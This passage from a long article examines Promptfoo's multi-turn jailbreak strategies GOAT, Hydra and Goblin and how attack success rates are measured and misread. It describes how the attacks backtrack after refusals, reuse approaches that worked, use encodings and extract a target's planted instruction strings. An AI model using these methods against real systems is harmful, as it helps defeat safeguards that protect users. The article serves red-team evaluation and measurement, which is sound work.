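Sauter announced Promptfoo's version in *Introducing GOAT* on 5 November 2024, about five weeks after the paper, and credited Meta's research. Promptfoo's *GOAT Technique for Jailbreaking LLMs* lists a default limit of five turns, as in the paper. Meta chose five so that conversations would fit into the 4,096-token context window of Llama 2 7B, the smallest among its targets. Few current applications have that constraint, and Pavlova and colleagues saw higher success rates with longer conversations in limited tests. Testers who have the budget for longer conversations therefore have good reason to raise `maxTurns`.

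GOAT's attacker model runs only on Promptfoo's servers, as it did in September 2025. A tester can read the messages that reach the target, the replies and the verdicts. Promptfoo doesn't identify the attacker model or publish its instructions on its GOAT pages, so a tester can't confirm from those pages that the model has all seven techniques or produces attacks as readily as Meta's model did. Promptfoo nevertheless quotes Meta's ten-attempt success rates on the strategy's page.

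Sauter calls the set of techniques "fully customizable" and promises to show how to add more, but the announcement ends without doing so. Promptfoo's documented settings for `goat` cover only conversation length, how history is handled and whether to continue after a success.

Promptfoo's overview of multi-turn strategies also gets GOAT's name wrong, calling it "Generalized Offensive Adversarial Testing", although the dedicated GOAT page has the correct name. The overview says the method refines a set of attack templates, but in Meta's design the attacker model writes each message itself, guided by descriptions and examples of the techniques.

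### Hydra: memory across a whole scan

Some applications can withstand any amount of persuasion because the model has no power to do what the attacker wants. In *Next Generation of Red Teaming for LLM Agents*, Klein, an engineer at Promptfoo, gives the example of a shop chatbot asked for another customer's order history. The shop's code takes the customer's identity from the login session, so the chatbot can't retrieve that history even if it agrees to. Klein recalls the embarrassment of watching Promptfoo's system "bang its head against the wall" when attacking such targets.

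Klein presents this as a failure of Crescendo, but the sample attack starts with the forbidden request and then tries one pretext after another instead of escalating gradually. The point about permissions still holds. Klein's answer was a new agent that first checks what the application can do, plans its attacks accordingly, and keeps its findings from one phase to the next.

Promptfoo added a similar kind of memory to its open-source tool with Hydra, released in version 0.119.5 around 10 November 2025. Promptfoo's *Hydra Multi-turn Strategy* describes an agent that reviews the conversation, chooses the next message, and has the plugin's grader check each reply. If the target refuses, the agent backtracks and tries another branch. The defaults are ten turns and ten backtracks, the same as in the Crescendo paper and PyRIT. A scan of 50 test cases could send the target 500 requests, or as many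 as 1,000 if refused turns don't count towards the ten.

Hydra adds a memory shared by all test cases in the same scan. If an approach gets the refund chatbot to make an exception in the third test case, Hydra can use it again in the fourth. This helps to find faults, but it makes the failure rate harder to interpret, because the 50 test cases are no longer independent and later ones have an advantage. The shared memory could also mislead a developer who reruns only the failed cases after a fix. It lasts for one scan, so a case that failed late in a long scan might now pass because Hydra no longer has a record of the approach that worked.

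Hydra can't backtrack on a target that keeps its own history, even though Promptfoo recommends it for "stateful agents". It can still change tactics within the conversation, so it works rather like GOAT with a higher turn limit and a shared memory of earlier tests.

Some evidence suggests that Hydra is stronger than Promptfoo's single-turn strategies. In D'Angelo's *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* (December 2025), Hydra succeeded in 78.5% of attacks, compared with 61.0% for the single-turn approach. The difference could come from the conversation, the shared memory or simply more tries. Two months earlier, Promptfoo had promoted its single-turn Meta-agent as up to 50% more effective than some unnamed multi-turn attacks, so a longer conversation doesn't guarantee a better attack.

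The name Hydra, at least, has spread beyond Promptfoo. In March 2026, the security company Praetorian announced multi-turn attacks named Crescendo, GOAT, Hydra and Mischievous User for its own tool, Augustus (*Single-Turn Jailbreaks Are Getting Caught. Real Attackers Have Conversations*, 2026). Mischievous User is also the name of a Promptfoo strategy from July 2025 that imitates a playful, persistent user.

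### Goblin: the same machinery with a different attacker

Goblin reuses Hydra's turns, backtracking and shared memory, with the same default limits, but the attacker model's instructions differ. According to Promptfoo's *Goblin Multi-turn Strategy*, they favour unusual encodings, logic problems and other indirect forms over natural language. Promptfoo suggests Hydra for general use and Goblin as an addition for applications that may face more skilled attackers. Promptfoo describes part of Goblin's approach as "IICL-style" without explaining the abbreviation.

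Promptfoo probably released Goblin between May and July 2026. A 7 May list of the pages on Promptfoo's website includes Hydra and GOAT but not Goblin, whose page was online by mid-July.

Both strategies rely on Promptfoo Cloud for the attacker agent and the shared memory, so a developer has to sign in or set the address of a remote generation server. The agent reviews the earlier turns to choose each message, so the target's replies also have to leave the developer's machine. The shop chatbot's replies could include real customers' orders, so the shop should run Hydra and Goblin against a copy of the chatbot filled with invented data.

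## What the success rates show, and how practitioners responded

The "ASR Increase*" column in Promptfoo's strategy catalogue lists 60–80% for `jailbreak`, `jailbreak:tree` and `jailbreak:composite`, 70–90% for the Meta-agent, Crescendo, GOAT and Hydra, and 20–30% for Base64 and most other encodings. Promptfoo's *Best Practices for Configuring AI Red Teaming* advises users to combine several "high-ASR" strategies, which gives them a reason to look at these numbers.

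In December 2025, D'Angelo argued in Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* that success rates from different papers often can't be compared because the papers differ in the number of attempts, the prompts and the judge. These differences can shift a reported rate by 50 percentage points or more, even if the attack is identical.

### The catalogue's ranges

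DagsHub's copy of the catalogue's data, from about August 2025, stores each success-rate range as fixed text. Each entry has fields for the strategy's description and cost, but none for the target, the prompts, the number of attempts or the judge. The asterisk is on the column heading, so any footnote would apply to every strategy. In early 2026 Promptfoo still listed the earlier range for each strategy that appears in both versions, although developers had newer models to test by then.

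The figures most likely mean an increase in failure rate, in percentage points, over sending the plugin's test cases unaltered. If so, 70–90% can't apply to every target, because a chatbot that already fails 40% of the unaltered tests can't rise by more than 60 points. The 50–70% for `retry` is also odd, because rerunning earlier failures would produce a high failure rate without any new attack.

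The GPT-5.2 results D'Angelo published in December 2025 roughly fit the ranges. Hydra's success rate was 74 points above the 4.3% baseline, and the single-turn rate was 57 points above it, just below the range for `jailbreak`.

Other models may give very different increases. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, a comparison of 15 models from May 2026, found that the attack success rate for GPT-5.4 rose from 2.74% with single-turn attacks to 24.68% with multi-turn ones. Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 18.10% to 73.35%, while Amazon's Nova Lite improved by almost 35 points. Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut its multi-turn rate by 45 points. Cisco sells AI security products, may have used different attacks from Promptfoo's, and measured increases from single-turn attacks instead of plain requests. But with this much variation between models, a developer can't learn much about a particular application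 from one range per strategy.

### GOAT's 97% and 88%

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in K attempts is then

1 − (1 − p)^K

D'Angelo gives the example of an attack that works 1% of the time. With 392 attempts at each request, it succeeds at least once on 98% of requests.

The success rates on Promptfoo's GOAT page, 97% for Llama 3.1 and 88% for GPT-4 Turbo, are Meta's results after ten attempts. If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the success rate per attempt is about 30% for Llama 3.1 (1 − 0.03^(1/10)) and about 19% for GPT-4 Turbo (1 − 0.12^(1/10)).

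That calculation assumes that every request is equally hard, and Meta's one-attempt results show otherwise. A single GOAT conversation succeeded on 84.5% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B and 70.9% of those to GPT-4 Turbo. If the chance per attempt had been 70.9% for every request to GPT-4 Turbo, ten attempts would have succeeded on practically all of them, but they failed on 12%. Most requests were probably easy for GOAT and a few close to impossible, and extra attempts add little in either case. Whenever requests differ in difficulty, the formula underestimates the average success rate of a single attempt.

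The one-attempt figures are in some doubt. *Tempest* (2025), a paper on another multi-turn attack, lists 46.6% for one GOAT attempt on GPT-4 and 70.9% for ten Crescendo attempts. The table of Meta's results in the previous section has these two numbers swapped, so one of the versions is probably wrong. If *Tempest* is right, ten Crescendo attempts did better than one GOAT attempt, but 46.6% is still far above 19%, so the point about difficulty still holds.

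Promptfoo documents no setting for repeating a `goat` conversation, so a one-attempt success rate is the better comparison for a scan. Passing is also stronger evidence when tests are repeated. A support chatbot that fails in one conversation in ten would still pass all five refund tests 59% of the time (0.9^5).

### Asking again without a jailbreak

D'Angelo took the 392 attempts, and much of the argument, from *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers at Microsoft. The researchers argue that success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and the prompts and judge measure those quantities accurately. They liken the usual practice to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another.

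Their main example is a study that reported success rates of 89% for a method called Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG. Generation Exploitation had 392 attempts at each request (eight replies at each of 49 settings of the target model), while GCG had one.

Chouldechova and colleagues reran part of that study on two Llama 2 models, this time drawing 49 replies at each setting. The chance that any single reply was harmful stayed around 20%, except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's output is). The share of requests with at least one harmful reply still rose with temperature. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from drawing many varied replies.

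They then took 160 requests from a benchmark of 17 jailbreak methods and sent each one to Llama 2 7B 50 times at high temperature, with no jailbreak. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in the benchmark had scored 88%, and many others had scored below 60%. The two tests used different judges, so the comparison is approximate, but a new attack needs to beat simple repetition.

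Promptfoo users can easily make the same mistake. `basic` sends each test case once, while `jailbreak` gets four attempts by default, so the difference in their success rates partly reflects the extra attempts. Sending each plain test case four times would make the comparison fairer.

Repetition probably doesn't explain Hydra's 78.5% success rate on GPT-5.2, though. Hydra's default limits allow between 10 and 20 requests. If the 4.3% baseline came from one independent attempt per test case, 10 attempts would raise it to at most 36% and 20 attempts to at most 58%.

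The requests themselves can also inflate a success rate. In the same benchmark, plain requests succeeded 31–52% of the time, depending on the model. Some of the supposedly harmful requests were ordinary questions, such as how subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues judged only one of the ten political requests to be a clear violation of OpenAI's policy.

D'Angelo recommends running the prompts without any strategy first and suspecting the test set if many of them "succeed". The refund chatbot's developer should read those cases, because some of the invented customers might be entitled to their refunds.

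### When the judge is wrong

D'Angelo adapts another example from Chouldechova and colleagues to show how a judge can make two equally vulnerable systems look different. Half of all attacks succeed against each system. On system A, the judge correctly flags 76% of the successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of the failed ones. On system B, those figures are 90% and 30%.

| System | True rate | Reported rate |
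|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.76 × 50% + 0.16 × 50% = 46% |
| B | 50% | 0.90 × 50% + 0.30 × 50% = 60% |

The judge is right 80% of the time on both systems, so readers can't detect the problem from its overall accuracy. The same problem can arise with two attacks on one system. For instance, an attack that confuses the target into rambling may produce more false alarms than one written in plain English. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend checking the judge separately for each target and each attack.

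D'Angelo writes that Promptfoo has tuned its judges "across millions of generations" and advises users to write specific grading criteria. The post doesn't include error rates for those judges, though D'Angelo tells readers to ask for such rates when they read a paper. The GPT-5.2 baseline of 4.3% offers some reassurance, because a grader that wrongly flagged much more than 4% of harmless replies would have produced a higher one. But that baseline comes from plain requests, and replies to those are mostly easy to grade. A tester who wants to compare strategies should grade a sample of replies from each by hand.

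A judge can also give different verdicts on the same reply. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), at the chipmaker Qualcomm, tested PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and Best-of-N, which makes random changes to a request and resends it until a version works. They used five open models as targets and two versions of Llama Guard as judges. They queried the judge ten times about each jailbreak and counted a success only if all ten verdicts were "harmful". This lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict. PAIR fell from 96% to 80%.

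The drop disappeared when the judge's temperature was set to zero. Crescendo's success rate under the ten-verdict rule was 86% at a temperature of zero and 32% at 1.0.

Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that single verdicts inflate success rates, but their own rule can understate them. If a judge recognises a harmful reply 95% of the time, it will do so ten times in a row only 60% of the time. A majority vote would be less strict. The paper gives the number of prompts as ten in the results but 1,000 in an appendix. Ten seems more likely, since nearly all the reported changes are even numbers, as they would be with ten prompts run five times each. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, though the effect of the judge's temperature is large.

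Testers who supply their own grading model should set its temperature to zero if they can, though its verdicts may still vary between runs. When Monteuuis and colleagues sent harmless prompts to two hosted Claude models at temperature zero, Haiku 4.5 gave matching answers 98.5% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 only 58.5%.

Resending a successful attack several times is also useful. For the shop, a message that wins a refund one time in ten still exposes a fault, but the developer needs to know that rate before testing a fix, because the same message would probably fail a single retest even if the fix did nothing.

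### The same number of calls

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, cite D'Angelo's post and try to solve the budget problem directly. They gave 11 single-turn attacks the same number of calls to the target and recorded how success grew with each call. Which attack came out ahead depended on where they stopped counting and on the target:

| Target | Calls allowed | TAP | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
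| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 60.5% | 43.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 91.5% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 50% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 12% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20 | 43% | 12% |

The Llama tests used different requests and a different judge from the other three, so the rates aren't comparable between the two groups. He et al. emphasise that simple attacks remain competitive. That holds for their main experiment, where Best-of-N averaged 81.3% over five targets at 100 calls, ahead of TAP at 70.3% and PAIR at 60.8%. But TAP did much better than Best-of-N on the three newer commercial models.

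PAIR's result may be too low. In the tests by He and colleagues, it ran as one stream of up to 100 rewrites, whereas Chao and colleagues had used many short streams because long ones became repetitive. The attacker model was also small, with seven billion parameters. The result is better evidence about Promptfoo's `jailbreak` with a high iteration limit than about PAIR as published.

Static attacks did surprisingly well. He and colleagues ran CipherChat with five encodings, including Base64 and Morse code, and it averaged 88.5% success over the same five targets. Promptfoo's catalogue suggests the opposite order, with 20–30% for each of those encodings and 60–80% for `jailbreak`. CipherChat had five tries and its prompts may do more than encode the request, so it isn't equivalent to Promptfoo's encoding strategies. But static strategies cost so little to run that the catalogue's estimate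 isn't a good reason to skip them.

Developers can run a similar comparison on their own application by giving two strategies the same limit:

```yaml
strategies:
  - id: best-of-n
    config:
      nSteps: 25
  - id: jailbreak
    config:
      numIterations: 25
```

With 50 test cases, this could take 2,500 requests. According to Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), Promptfoo's free edition allows 10,000 probes a month, so one such comparison could use a quarter of the allowance. Even with equal limits, the total costs would differ because `jailbreak` also uses an attacker model. *Fair ASR* also doesn't cover conversations, so it doesn't rank Crescendo, GOAT or Hydra.

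### How Promptfoo chooses its papers

D'Angelo writes that Promptfoo tracks more than 400 papers and selects methods for "real-world effectiveness and efficiency". In the post, D'Angelo calls academic jailbreaks "existence proofs" and says Promptfoo often can't reproduce a published success rate without reconstructing details the paper left out.

These are sensible criteria, but the post doesn't report how any paper scored on them. The criteria also don't explain why the catalogue includes GCG, which Promptfoo itself rates as high in cost, with a 0–10% increase in success rate. The post lists the Meta-agent and Hydra among Promptfoo's most efficient strategies but gives no figures for either. Both depend on Promptfoo's cloud service, so the company has a commercial interest in recommending them.

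None of the measurement papers reports a test of Promptfoo's own versions of the attacks, so their results for PAIR, TAP and Crescendo apply to Promptfoo only as far as its adaptations behave like the originals.

### Objections and imitations

In June 2026 yeomjiwonyeom (2026), a contributor to Strands Agents, proposed adding GOAT to the toolkit in *feat(redteam): add GOAT multi-turn attack strategy*, partly because Promptfoo runs its version on its own servers and users can't extract the prompts. The contributor concluded that there was "effectively no open implementation", and the project accepted the code two days later.

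The objection to Promptfoo was fair, but the conclusion was wrong, because Praetorian had released an open-source GOAT in its tool Augustus that March. By May, the documentation for garak, NVIDIA's open-source vulnerability scanner, also described one. Users of garak can choose the attacker model, replace its instructions and add techniques, the kind of customisation Sauter had promised for Promptfoo's version.

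The proposal also shows why the hidden attacker model matters. GOAT failed to extract the target's instructions in five turns with a Claude model as the attacker, but with Mistral Large 3 it extracted three planted strings from the same weakly protected target on the first turn. These were only two demonstration runs, but yeomjiwonyeom warns that an attacker model with heavy safety training may refuse its role and make the target look safer than it is.

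Strands Agents now checks for such refusals and marks the attack as an error unless an earlier turn already succeeded. Promptfoo users can look for them in the transcripts. Strands Agents also advises testers to run a mix of strategies, because which one works depends on the target and the goal. This advice is more cautious than giving each strategy a fixed percentage.

The project page for Praetorian's Augustus (2026) credits both Promptfoo's strategy and the benchmark Tau-bench as the inspiration for Mischievous User. The earlier release announcement, *Augustus v0.0.9* (2026), credited only Tau-bench.

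The project page cites papers for Crescendo and GOAT but gives no source for Hydra. Like Promptfoo's version, Augustus's Hydra defaults to ten turns and ten backtracks, turns off backtracking for stateful targets, and offers a memory shared between test cases. Given the shared name and features, it very likely comes from Promptfoo, whose own documentation similarly does not mention PAIR.

### Popularity

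*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) lists Promptfoo among the most widely adopted frameworks, together with PyRIT, garak and a Meta benchmark. Agent Security Index counted 26,998 GitHub stars for Promptfoo on 9 November 2026, compared with 9,967 for garak and 4,777 for PyRIT. Any GitHub user can star a project to bookmark it, and Promptfoo began as a tool for evaluating prompts, so some of its stars probably come from people who have never run a red-team scan.

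Recommendations and tool comparisons have similar limits as evidence. OpenAI's developer guide directs users to Promptfoo, but OpenAI owns Promptfoo and the guide includes no test results. Praetorian's comparison of Augustus, garak and Promptfoo lists the number of attacks and supported providers, and Praetorian also sells multi-turn testing. Agent Security Index compares 16 tools by licence, release date and features, but has no lab results yet.
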